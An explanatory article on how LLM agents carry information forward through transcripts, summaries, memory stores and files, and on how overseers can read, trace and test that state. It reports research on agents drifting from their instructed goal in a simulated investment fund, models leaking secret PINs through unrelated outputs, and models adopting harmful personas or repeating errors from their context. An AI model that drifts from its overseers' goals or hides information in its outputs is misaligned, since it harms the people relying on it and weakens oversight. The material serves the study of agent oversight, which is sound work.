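# How Information Flows Through an LLM Agent's Transcripts, Summaries, Retrieval and Scratchpads

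## What does an LLM agent carry from one step to the next?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools, so that it can search files, run programs, send mail or browse the web, and then act on the results. The harness, the software around the model, runs the loop. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores its outputs. Coding assistants and automated office assistants commonly work this way.

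A single task can take an agent hundreds of steps, and users expect it to remember on step 300 what they asked for on step 1. The model itself has no memory that carries over between steps. Information from an earlier step reaches a later one only if the harness stores it and gives it back to the model, or if the agent left it in its environment. Most of this information is ordinary text, so an overseer can read much of what the agent carries forward, though that may not be enough to predict what the agent will do.

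### The stateless model call

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request in a prompt, together with instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user, which ends the turn.

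Each of these model calls starts with only the prompt. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless, which means the developer sends the full conversation every time. OpenAI's developer documentation likewise describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers. Anthropic's version, still in beta, drops a conversation five minutes after the last request, while OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and conversation objects for longer. Even when the company stores the conversation, the model still has to process the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all of it as input on each new request.

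Anthropic's guide points out that a developer can write the earlier assistant turns in a conversation, so those turns may not have come from Claude. The model has no private record to check them against, so the agent's only history in the next call is what the prompt contains.

### How the harness builds the context

The context is the text that the model receives on one call. Two lines describe a step of an agent:

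context = assemble(system message, summary, recent transcript, retrieved items, notes)

action drawn from P(action | context)

The system message holds the standing instructions. The transcript is the running record of messages, tool calls and tool results, in order. P(action | context) is the probability that the model produces this action given this context. The harness usually samples the model's output, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

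In *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025) write the context in general form as C = A(c1, …, cn), where the function A assembles the components. The components are instructions, outside knowledge, tool definitions, memory of earlier interactions, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. The probability of an output Y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given C and the tokens before it. C must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call.

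The assembly function involves many small design decisions. In Codex, the prompt opens with the system message, the tool definitions and the model's instructions. Next come a description of what the agent may do without asking, any instructions from the user's configuration and project files, a note of the current folder, and then the request. When the user changes folder mid-conversation, Codex appends a new note and leaves the old one in place, so the model sees both. It does this because an unchanged opening lets the server reuse earlier computation. Once the prompt grows past a threshold, the harness compacts it by replacing older parts of the transcript with a shorter summary or dropping them.

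An agent also writes to memory as it works. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this loop with two equations. In the first, the agent chooses an action based on its current input, its goals and what it reads from memory. In the second, an update function produces the next state of memory from the old one, the action and its result. Because stored entries influence later actions, whose results are stored in turn, one bad entry can affect many later steps. Du also classifies designs by what controls the writing. Some harnesses follow fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns. Others, such as the well-known MemGPT, let the model decide through tool calls, and a few train the model to manage its memory.

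### The channels

A channel is any route by which information from an earlier step reaches a later model call. Persistent state is everything that outlasts a single call and can affect a later one. The table lists the main channels in current agents. Products differ in the details, and few use all of them.

| Channel | Who writes it | When a later call reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
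| System message and instruction files | Developers, operators, users | On every call | Until a person changes it |
| Transcript | The user, the model and the tools; the harness appends each item | On every call in the session | Until compaction or the end of the session, unless the harness saves it |
| Summary | A model, when the harness compacts the transcript | On every call after the compaction | Until the next compaction rewrites it |
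| Retrieved memory | The model, a separate extraction program, or people who load documents | When a search returns it | Across sessions, until a person or a rule deletes it |
| Reflection or recorded lesson | The model, usually after a task | At the start of later tasks, or when a search returns it | Across tasks, until a later update rewrites it |
| Scratchpad: reasoning before an answer | The model | Within the same call; later only if the harness sends it back | One call, or as long as the harness keeps it |
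| Scratchpad: notes in a file | The model, through a file tool | When the agent opens the file or the harness loads it | Until someone edits or deletes the file |
| Files and other artefacts in the world | The agent, through its actions | When a tool call shows the changed file, inbox or web page | As long as the change remains in place |

Retrieved memories are often stored in a vector store, a database that holds texts with numerical representations of their meaning and returns the texts closest in meaning to a query. A reflection is a conclusion the model writes about its own past, which the harness stores for later use. A scratchpad is working material, either reasoning that precedes an answer or notes in a file.

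The column on authorship matters because people's instructions and the agent's own notes both reach the model as text in its context. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), uses the coding agent Claude Code as an example. People write its standing instructions in one kind of file, and Claude keeps its own notes as another kind of memory, based on corrections and patterns it comes across. A convention that a project's maintainers approved deserves more weight than the agent's guess, but if the harness stores them together without labels, the model can give the guess too much weight.

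Artefacts are the least obvious entry in the table, because nobody needs to intend them as memory. Bolin notes that a coding agent's primary output is often the code on the user's machine. An agent that opens the same project a week later reads that code, including any half-finished functions and comments from the earlier run. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artefact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier, as a folded page corner shows a reader where she stopped. They proved that a history containing an artefact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about what comes next. They then trained simple navigation programs to find a goal on a grid. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action and the shortest path visible on the ground earned more reward than one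 with 64 weights and no visible path. These were small reinforcement-learning agents, not language models, so the result supports the general idea that artefacts can serve as memory but is little evidence of how much an LLM agent relies on its own.

Some persistent state affects an agent without passing through the context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts permissions, credentials, lists of open tasks and commitments to outside parties as state, alongside memories. For example, a saved credential can keep granting access long after the user wanted it to lapse. A tool call that should fail then succeeds, even though the model may never see the credential.

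### State that is not text

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They shape every action, but in ordinary use they stay fixed, so they carry no new information from one step to the next. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out fixed weights for much the same reason, though it covers experimental designs, such as Titans, that update part of the network while it runs.

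The KV cache stores the model's internal computations for the tokens it has already read. Zhoubian and colleagues class it as a transient computational state, with no independent interface for reading or changing it. Providers can keep the cache between calls and reuse it when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, which saves time and money. The cache adds no information, because the model could recompute the same values from the prompt.

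An agent can also carry information forward in encrypted items that its operator cannot read. Codex sends back the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, and its current compaction method returns an item with encrypted content that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The harness stores these items and passes them on, but even a person with complete access to the user's machine would see only meaningless characters.

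### Measuring the influence of a stored item

The remaining definitions use an example from Chen's *Governance Decay* (2026). An office assistant handles a company's email, and its stored memory contains one standing rule, which is never to email anyone outside the company. When a user asks it to forward a draft contract to an external lawyer, the assistant refuses and sends the draft to a colleague instead.

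How much did the rule matter? Let m be a stored item and a an action. The influence of m on a is:

P(a | context with m) − P(a | context without m)

In an invented example, the assistant sends the contract to the lawyer in 2 runs out of 100 when the rule is in the context and in 90 out of 100 when it is not. The rule's influence on sending is then 0.02 − 0.90, or −0.88. This value applies only to this action in this context. If the request is to mail a colleague instead, the rule's influence should be near zero. If the rule appears twice in the context, removing either copy alone may change nothing, so each copy will seem to have no influence even though the two together determine the outcome.

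Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this quantity, or something close to it, in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave shopping agents a memory file of eight short procedures, which a model had distilled from 128 successful purchases in a simulated web shop. The last procedure advised moving to the next page of results when the current page showed no plausible match. The researchers deleted only that procedure and ran the agents on 50 shopping tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, clicks on the next-page button fell from 421 to 181, or from 68% of all actions to 32%. With GPT-5-mini, they fell from 559 to 246, or from 61% to 31%. Completed purchases that met the request rose from 7 to 14 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 18 to 23 with GPT-5-mini. Each condition ran only once, and the figures cover whole tasks, so they include the effects of early clicks on later ones.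 Even so, a drop of at least 30 percentage points in both models is hard to attribute to chance.

A system can also make the same comparison before it stores a memory. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and an assistant that wrongly stores "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later the user wants a steakhouse for a birthday, and the assistant filters out beef. The paper's method generates test requests before it stores a candidate memory: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where a change of person, time or scope makes it risky to apply. A model answers each request with and without the memory. The differences contribute to a score, the Counterfactual Memory Treatment Effect, which the method uses to decide whether to keep the memory.

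### Overt and subtle influence

An influence is overt if a careful reader could predict it from the content of the stored item. The mail rule is an overt influence on the assistant's refusal. An overt influence can still be incorrect or harmful, as with the false note about the vegetarian user, since anyone who read that note would expect a problem at the steakhouse.

An influence is subtle if such a reader would not predict it. It can take three forms.

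The simplest failure is omission. After a long session, the harness compacts the transcript into a summary that lists the contract, the lawyer's name and the remaining work, but leaves out the rule. The user repeats the request and the assistant sends the contract. Every sentence in the summary is true, so a reader who had never seen the original would see nothing wrong. The useful test compares a context containing the summary with one containing the passages it replaced, rather than with one where the summary is simply deleted. Chen, who measured such losses across seven models, defines the damage as the probability of a forbidden action after compaction minus its probability before, on the same request.

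A pattern is spread across many entries. Suppose the rule is still in the context, and the transcript also contains sixty requests to forward a document. The assistant carried out each one at once without looking at the address. All sixty recipients were colleagues, so no single entry breaks the rule or is even relevant to it. The sixty-first request names the external lawyer. If these examples make the assistant more likely to send the document, the influence comes from the repetition, and someone checking the entries one by one would miss it.

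A rule can also leave a statistical trace. Suppose the assistant makes up a list of reference numbers for outgoing mail while the rule is in its context, and saves the list. The numbers look random and have no apparent connection to recipients. But the probability of every token depends on the whole context, so the rule may have slightly changed which numbers the assistant produced. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, recovered secret PINs from lists of this kind. The trace counts as an influence on the agent only if a later call that reads the list also acts differently because of the trace.

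The boundary between overt and subtle depends on the reader. A person who has the full transcript beside the summary may spot the missing rule, and a specialist may notice a pattern that a tired reviewer misses. The definitions assume a careful reader who sees the stored item but not the record it came from, because that is all most people see when they open an agent's memory file.

### Three levels of observability

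Observability is how well an overseer can read an item, trace where it came from and test what effect it had. Different levels of observability require different tools.

A person can read the content only if they have access to the store and can understand the text. For example, an overseer of the mail assistant can open the memory file and check whether the rule is still there.

Tracing requires provenance, a record of an item's source, date and later changes. Suppose the file also contains the line "the external lawyer is cleared to receive drafts". The overseer needs to know whether a director wrote it, the assistant inferred it from an incoming email, or it is what remains of a longer sentence after three rounds of summarising. The AAIF guide lists what an operator needs to know when a stored item leads to a bad result: what the agent retrieved, where it came from, when it was written,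 and whether something newer had already replaced it. Plain files provide some of this information if the project keeps old versions, but many other stores provide it only if their designers built that in.

To test the effect, the overseer has to estimate the influence formula. This takes a copy of the exact context, the same model, and enough repeated runs to tell a real difference from the model's ordinary variation, preferably in a setting where no mail is really sent.

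Being able to read an item is different from knowing where it came from, what it omits, or how it affects the agent. Nobody outside the provider can read Codex's encrypted compaction item, but a harness that logs its calls can record which conversation produced it, and an experimenter can swap it for a plain-text summary and compare what the agent does. Anyone can read the mail assistant's summary, but they would need the original transcript or a test to discover that a rule is missing.

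## How does an agent move information between its context and its stores?

An agent can store far more text than fits in its context window, so the model or the harness has to keep moving text in and out. In MemGPT, an influential early example from 2023, the model manages its own memory through function calls. Many later agents use similar components.

### The parts of MemGPT

Operating systems can give a program more memory than the computer physically has by moving data between fast memory and disk. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models, with the context window as the fast memory and two databases as the disk.

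The context has three parts:

- The system instructions describe the memory system and the functions the model can call. The model cannot change them.
- The working context is a fixed-size block of text for key facts about the user and the agent's persona. The model can edit it, but only by calling a function.
- The message queue holds recent messages, function calls and their results. Its first entry is a running summary of the messages that have already left the queue.

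Outside the context, the harness automatically saves every incoming message and every model output to recall storage. Archival storage holds texts of any length, such as documents and long notes, and the model can write to it and search it.

The harness tracks how full the context is. At a first threshold (the paper suggests 70% of the window), it adds a "memory pressure" warning to the queue. The model can then save anything important to the working context or the archive. At a second threshold, such as 100%, the harness evicts the oldest messages from the queue, for example half a window's worth, and produces a new summary from the old summary and the evicted messages. The originals stay in recall storage indefinitely, where the model can search for them.

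The model uses function calls to write to its stores and search them, and the harness checks each call before running it. Search results arrive in pages so that one large search cannot fill the context window. When a search finds old messages in recall storage, the harness adds them to the back of the message queue, beside the newest messages.

The model can also chain function calls by setting the flag `request_heartbeat=true`, which makes the harness run the model again as soon as the function finishes. This lets the model search, read the first page of results, ask for the second and then answer. Without the flag, the harness waits for another event, such as a user message or a scheduled timer. If the model omits the flag on a search, it doesn't see the results until then.

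### What the 2023 tests found

The GPT-4 model in these tests had a context window of 8,192 tokens, while some models now accept more than a million. The scores are mainly of historical interest, but we can still learn from the failures.

In the first test, the agent had to answer a question about five earlier chat sessions of roughly a dozen messages each. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without MemGPT and 92.5% with it. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 93.4% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 38.7% to 66.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

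However, the models without MemGPT saw only a lossy summary of the earlier sessions, while MemGPT could search the full text. Much of the gain may have come from access to the original words rather than from letting the model manage its memory. The reported comparison doesn't include a model that read all five sessions in full, which could have separated the two effects. At the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, the sessions total about 3,000 tokens, which would have fit in GPT-4's window.

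The second test is better evidence for chained function calls. Packer and colleagues gave the models 140 pairs of random identifiers, all of which fit in GPT-4's window. The value of one pair could be the key to another. GPT-4 alone never found the answer when the chain needed three or more extra lookups, while GPT-4 with MemGPT still succeeded at four. With GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, MemGPT began to fail at two because the models made too few lookups.

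MemGPT had a similar problem when it answered 50 questions from a Wikipedia archive. The article with the answer often ranked below the first dozen results. MemGPT could have reached it by paging through more results, but it often stopped too early.

### One change of address

Suppose an assistant orders things for a user, and its working context contains the line "Address: 9 Harbour Road". In March the user writes that she has moved and that, from 1 April, everything should go to 14 Mill Lane except her mother's prescriptions, which should still go to Harbour Road. In June she asks the assistant to reorder a prescription for her mother.

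| Step | Where the new information is | What the log holds | What can go wrong without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sends the message | In the queue and recall storage, word for word | The message | The working context still has the old address, so the model sees both |
| The model edits the working context | Also in the working context | The function call and its result | The model saves "14 Mill Lane" without the exception, or never makes the call |
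| After the warning, the model writes a note to the archive | Also in the archive | The warning and the function call | The model saves nothing, or leaves an older note with the old address beside the new one |
| The harness evicts the message | The exact wording is now only in recall storage | The original message | The context may now contain only the shortened version |
| The harness rewrites the summary | Possibly in the summary too | The new summary | The summary mentions the move but not the exception |
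| In June, the model searches for the address | No new copy | The query and the results it returned | The model does not search, or stops before the right page |
| The harness brings a message back | Also at the back of the queue | The retrieved message | The search returns an older message, or the model follows the shortened line instead |

The harness would return an error for a badly formed function call, but it would not catch a well-formed call that saves only half of what the user said. If the model makes no call, the log has no entry for that decision, so an overseer has to notice that something is missing.

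The prescription request is the hardest moment because the working context already contains a current, correct address, so there is little to prompt the model to look for another. Du calls this kind of failure "memory blindness", in which the agent has no indication that the fact it needs is in storage. The user's message is still in recall storage, word for word, but it helps only if the model searches for it.

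Du also notes that these failures tend to be silent. A failed tool call produces an error message, whereas evicting the wrong record makes a later answer slightly worse. Finding the cause takes detailed logs of memory operations, which few systems keep. Du recommends preferring the newest record and giving the user's own statements more weight than the agent's inferences. Those rules would stop the assistant from sending the user's own parcels to Harbour Road. They would not prevent the mistake with the prescription, because the general rule and the exception arrived in the same message and both still apply.

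MemGPT does at least make the mistake recoverable, because an overseer can compare the working context with the original message and see what the model left out. Wu and Gartner (2026), in *Context Cartography*, predict that losses stay bounded over repeated rounds of compaction if the original text is archived first, but build up if it is destroyed. They propose this as a test and do not report having run it. The next section covers which details summaries tend to lose, including rules.

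### Letta's blocks, background agents and version history

MemGPT grew into Letta, a platform for building agents. Letta turned the working context into memory blocks, which are labelled sections of text with a size limit and an optional description of their purpose. It stores each block in a database and copies the block's current value into the context on every call. A developer can make a block read-only, such as one that holds company policies, so that the memory functions cannot change it.

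Several agents can share a block, which adds another way to lose information. When a program updates a block through Letta's developer interface, the new text replaces the whole block, and every agent with access sees the change immediately. Suppose the assistant has added the prescription exception to a shared customer block. If a nightly program then refreshes that block from a customer database that has no such field, the exception disappears without an error, because the update worked as designed.

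Letta also moved some memory work out of the conversation. Letta's *Sleep-time agents* describes background agents that share the main agent's memory and can change it while the main agent does other work. The main agent may therefore start a task with new notes that it did not write.

Letta currently keeps memory as Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting) in a repository managed by Git, a program that records file versions. Letta's *MemFS* explains that files in a folder named `system/` go into the system message on every turn. For the other files, the model always sees the folder tree and opens a file when it seems relevant. The agent can move files in and out of `system/`, so it controls what it sees on every turn as well as what it keeps. If it saves the prescription exception under a vague name outside that folder, the exception is still in memory, but the model may never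 open that file.

Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes how background agents review recent conversations, either after a set number of user messages or when the harness compacts the context. They save useful lessons without interrupting the main agent. Another routine backs up and reorganises untidy memory, splitting long files and merging duplicates, with a target of 15 to 25 focused files. Each background agent works on a separate copy of the memory, and Git merges the results.

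Version history solves part of the tracing problem. An overseer can see when the address line changed, what it was before and the commit message. But the history covers only committed changes, and an edit on one machine becomes the agent's memory elsewhere only after the agent commits and pushes it. Merging can also leave contradictions in memory. Git reports a conflict when two edits change the same lines, but if one background agent corrects the address in the user's profile while another copies the old address into a project file, both edits merge cleanly.

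### Files that agents read at start-up

Other agents use a simpler system of plain files. Claude Code loads the instruction files and Claude's own notes at the start of each session, but according to Anthropic, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes. A person who opens the notes file sees all of it, so she could easily assume that the model has also read line 230.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines. Its *Memory Overview* describes a file for long-term facts, `MEMORY.md`, which loads at the start of every direct-message session, and a separate file of notes for each day. Today's and yesterday's notes load automatically, but the agent has to search for older ones. If the assistant wrote the change of address only in the daily notes, it would see the new address for two days and then have to search for it.

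OpenClaw gives a warning similar to MemGPT's. Shortly before compaction, the harness runs an extra turn that reminds the model to save anything durable. The default instructions tell the model to usually give no visible reply, so the user normally doesn't see this turn. She has to open the file to find out whether the model saved the address.

An optional background process decides which daily notes to promote to `MEMORY.md`. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* explains that it runs at 3 a.m. by default and gives each candidate a weighted score:

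- relevance when retrieved: 0.30
- frequency: 0.24
- variety of queries and days on which it came up: 0.15
- recency: 0.15
- recurrence over several days: 0.10
- density of concepts: 0.06

A candidate must also pass minimum thresholds for its overall score, how often searches have recalled it, and how many different queries found it. Before writing, the process checks the live daily file and skips any text that someone has since deleted.

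This formula favours facts that the agent has already needed. The prescription exception is important, but it would probably stay in the daily notes because the user mentions it once and nobody asks about it for two months. An overseer can use one OpenClaw command to find out why a candidate was or wasn't promoted, and another to preview promotions. The process also writes a diary for people to read, but OpenClaw excludes it from promotion, and reading it doesn't replace reading `MEMORY.md`. The process can also fail to run if the agent's regular wake-up signal is off. The status command then reports it as "blocked", but a user who never checks would only see that the memory file has stopped growing.

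ChatGPT has moved in the same direction. Its first memory feature, from April 2024, saved notes during a conversation, usually when the user asked it to remember something. The notes often went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system, released in 2026, in which a background process draws on many past conversations and rewrites the memory over time. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can review and correct a summary of the memory. The summary is more convenient than a long list of old notes, but it may leave out a detail that affects an answer.

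An agent can check a note when it uses it instead of keeping every note up to date. GitHub (2026) describes shared memory for its Copilot coding agents in which an agent verifies a stored fact, such as the project's log format, before applying it. This works well for code because the agent can look at the current files. The assistant in the address example has nothing similar to check, so its best evidence is what the user said.

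### SOMEM: organised notes linked to the original record

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SOMEM, a system that combines model-written notes with a complete record of past interactions. It has three main layers. Source holds the original interactions, which the agent cannot alter. Topic holds Markdown notes that the agent writes, groups and revises as it sees fit. Core is a short file of lasting preferences and requirements that the agent selects from Topic. The harness loads Core for every question.

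Each statement in a Topic note has a footnote with the date of the event and a link to the Source record. The note on the user's address could list both homes, with a date for each, and link to the March message. Whenever the agent edits its notes, the harness checks that Source is unchanged, that the links work and that the dates and file structure are valid. If a check fails, the harness rejects the edit and keeps the previous version. After accepting an edit, it rebuilds a timeline, a list of recent entries and an index of links between notes.

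These checks prevent an agent from breaking the links from its notes to the evidence, but they do not show that a note is true or complete. "The user moved to 14 Mill Lane in April", with a working link to the right message, would pass every check and still omit the prescriptions. SOMEM has an optional step that generates a factual question about each new interaction and, if the memory cannot supply the answer, repairs it. That would catch the omission only if the question was about the prescriptions.

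On LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations, SOMEM scored 88.96% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both writing and reading the memory. The same model scored 84.22% when it read the whole history directly, and the best competing memory system scored 86.30%. When the researchers removed one layer at a time, the score fell to 86.04% without the Topic notes and to 80.32% without Source, which holds the originals. Removing Source hurt most on questions about a single fact, where the score fell from 94.53% to 83.35%. Overall, removing the originals lowered the score about three times as much as removing the notes, though each condition ran only once and the agent had written its notes with Source available.

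SOMEM did worse on questions about facts that later change, such as an address. Even if the record holds both addresses, the model reading it can pick the wrong one. On LongMemEval-S, another test of long-term memory, SOMEM scored 77.56% on these questions, while the model that read the full history scored 92.31% and two other memory systems scored above 91%. The result depends heavily on the model. When Fu and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash for both jobs, SOMEM scored 91.03%.

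### Who decides what to keep?

In most of these systems, more than one component decides what to store. In MemGPT and SOMEM, the harness saves every message by a fixed rule, and the model chooses which facts to put in its notes. Letta and OpenClaw let the model write notes during a conversation, then use a background process to revise or promote them. OpenClaw's process promotes notes by a formula, while Letta's uses additional agents. In ChatGPT's newer system, the background process makes most of these decisions.

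A fixed rule is the easiest to predict, and an overseer can work out from the rule alone what the store should contain. It also performs surprisingly well. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten memory designs, including an earlier version of Letta with MemGPT-style memory functions. Qwen3-32B correctly answered 47.0% of questions about long chat histories with a simple keyword index over the raw text, and 27.7% with Letta, which used about 26 times as much energy.

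This result does not show that model-managed memory is worse in general. Keyword search does well when a question repeats the words of the original, and less well when the agent has to recognise a paraphrase or combine several facts. When the model decides what to keep, the quality of the memory depends on how capable the model is. The researchers had to limit Letta's function calls because small models sometimes issued hundreds of duplicate writes. Another design, MIRIX, failed completely with a very small model, which could not produce valid function calls and left a corrupted store.

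Training may improve those decisions. Du describes Agentic Memory, a system that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to store, retrieve, summarise and discard. The trained model learned to summarise intermediate results before the context was full, and it outperformed the other memory systems on five benchmarks. But it is hard to tell why the model discards a particular record, and it could learn to delete information that matters for safety.

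Background processes have more time and can compare many conversations, but their changes may arrive too late. Omri and colleagues replayed 20 multi-session tasks, starting a new session every five seconds. When memory updates ran in the background, five of the memory designs tested, including Letta, answered some questions from memory that was at least one session out of date. Five seconds is a short gap between sessions for a human user, but some updates took more than 100 seconds.

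In the address example, the user could announce her move, open a new chat a minute later and place an order that goes to Harbour Road. By the time anyone investigates, the background process has finished and the file contains the right address. To explain the mistake, an overseer would need to know when the process saved the new address and which version of the file the model read when it handled the order.

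## How do past transcripts shape what an agent does next?

A transcript can affect an agent through its content and the pattern it sets. The content includes the user's instructions, the results of tool calls and any commitments the agent made. If the mail assistant promised on Monday to send a report by Friday, anyone reading that promise would expect the assistant to send it.

The pattern is how the agent has behaved so far, including how careful it was, how often it was wrong, and how readily it agreed with the user. The earlier example of sixty forwarded documents was invented, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that patterns in a transcript change what models do. The size of the effect varies widely between models, and some newer models resist it.

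### Why models continue the conduct on the page

Language models first learn by predicting the next token of existing text, and good predictions often depend on working out what kind of text it is. If the first ten answers in a document are careless, the eleventh probably will be too. The model infers something about the process that produced the text and uses it to predict what comes next, which *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Feng and Radmard, 2025) calls contextual inference. In a conversation, the model predicts what this particular assistant would write, given how it has behaved so far.

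Developers rely on the same ability when they put a few worked examples in a prompt so that the model will copy the method. An agent's earlier turns look much like worked examples, but nobody has checked them.

Later training works against this by teaching models to be helpful and harmless whatever the context. Sometimes that training has the stronger effect. According to *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, models that play a fictional character often drift back to a generic "helpful assistant" style in longer conversations, because the requested personality is too weak to overcome the default.

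### Personas in yes-or-no answers

Feng and Radmard tested how little text a model needs to infer a persona. They used two fairly small models, Mistral Small 24B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, and worked in four steps:

1. They gave the model one of two persona prompts. One made it well behaved, and the other made it give bad advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sport.
2. The model answered questions where safety mattered, and then nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" The researchers recorded how likely it was to answer yes or no.
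3. They picked the nonsense questions that best distinguished the two personas, and paired each with the answer that one persona favoured more than the other did.
4. They put these questions and answers in a new context and tested the model on safety questions again.

To score the result, they took sample answers that each persona had written earlier and measured how probable the model now found them:

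score = [log P(good answers) − log P(bad answers)] − the same difference with random yes-or-no answers

A negative score means the yes-or-no answers made bad advice more likely. In most cases the model moved towards the persona that had given those answers. Mistral did so in every area of advice, most strongly in sport. Llama was less consistent. Its financial advice barely changed, and only the answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every area.

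Every condition used the same nonsense questions in the same order, so neither topic nor length can explain the difference. The influence is also subtle, since nobody could predict worse medical advice from a list of answers about teaspoons and magnets.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. The researchers chose the questions that would show the strongest effect and measured the probability of prewritten answers rather than the advice the model would give. Radmard's summary reports the direction of the effects but not their size.

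When the researchers left out the persona prompt while collecting the yes-or-no answers but kept the dangerous advice in the context, Mistral's later answers moved in the opposite direction from what was expected. Radmard suggests that the model may have become defensive after seeing bad advice it could not explain. If so, even an overseer who knew where the answers came from could have predicted the wrong effect.

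Larger models can also pick up a persona from ordinary facts. Berczi, Kim and colleagues studied this in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, using harmless questions and answers that together point to a historical figure. A model with these in its context can take on the figure's persona when it answers unrelated questions. The effect appeared in Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B, with varying strength. It did not appear with three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, so models don't draw a persona from every pattern in their context.

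### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. That chance falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but they found that p falls as a run gets longer.

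The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B did best of the models in this test, but its chance of a perfect run dropped below 50% within 15 turns.

The decline could come from the longer context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so a correct addition to a wrong total did not count as a new mistake.

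When the history contained no errors, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly accurate on turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models had mostly overcome the problem of length, but they still made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

Reasoning helped much more than model size. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The training that teaches models to reason also rewards them for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier turns reduced the problem, while asking them to check their work did not fully solve it.

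A mistake can also persist because the model treats it as a fact. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, process a list of records and number each one. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's own history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, even though the records were still in its context and it could have recounted them. When Serval put the correct number before each new message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in every run.

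This second kind of influence is overt, because anyone who spotted the wrong number could predict the ones that followed. It is a realistic problem for agents that maintain running totals or lists of completed steps.

Current models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was roughly one-fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex harness. But longer tasks are harder, and the benchmark does not vary the errors in the history, so it cannot show whether these models still imitate their own earlier mistakes.

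### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it with a simulated investment fund. The system message told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then encouraged it to pursue the other goal, without instructing it to switch.

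All four models tested, which date from 2024, drifted from their original goal to some extent. In some runs the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to its original goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to the original goal after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell the stocks they had bought for profit more often than they bought new stocks that conflicted with the original goal.

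Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and a simpler score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that conflict with it) / total budget

The score is 0 if all the money fits the goal and 1 if all of it conflicts with it. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near 0, so on this test the original problem had largely disappeared.

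Drift came back when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally took actions that increased the drift. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and put new money in the right stocks, but did not sell the wrong ones.

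A model's own history can have the same effect. The researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the system message to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched too when it could reason first.

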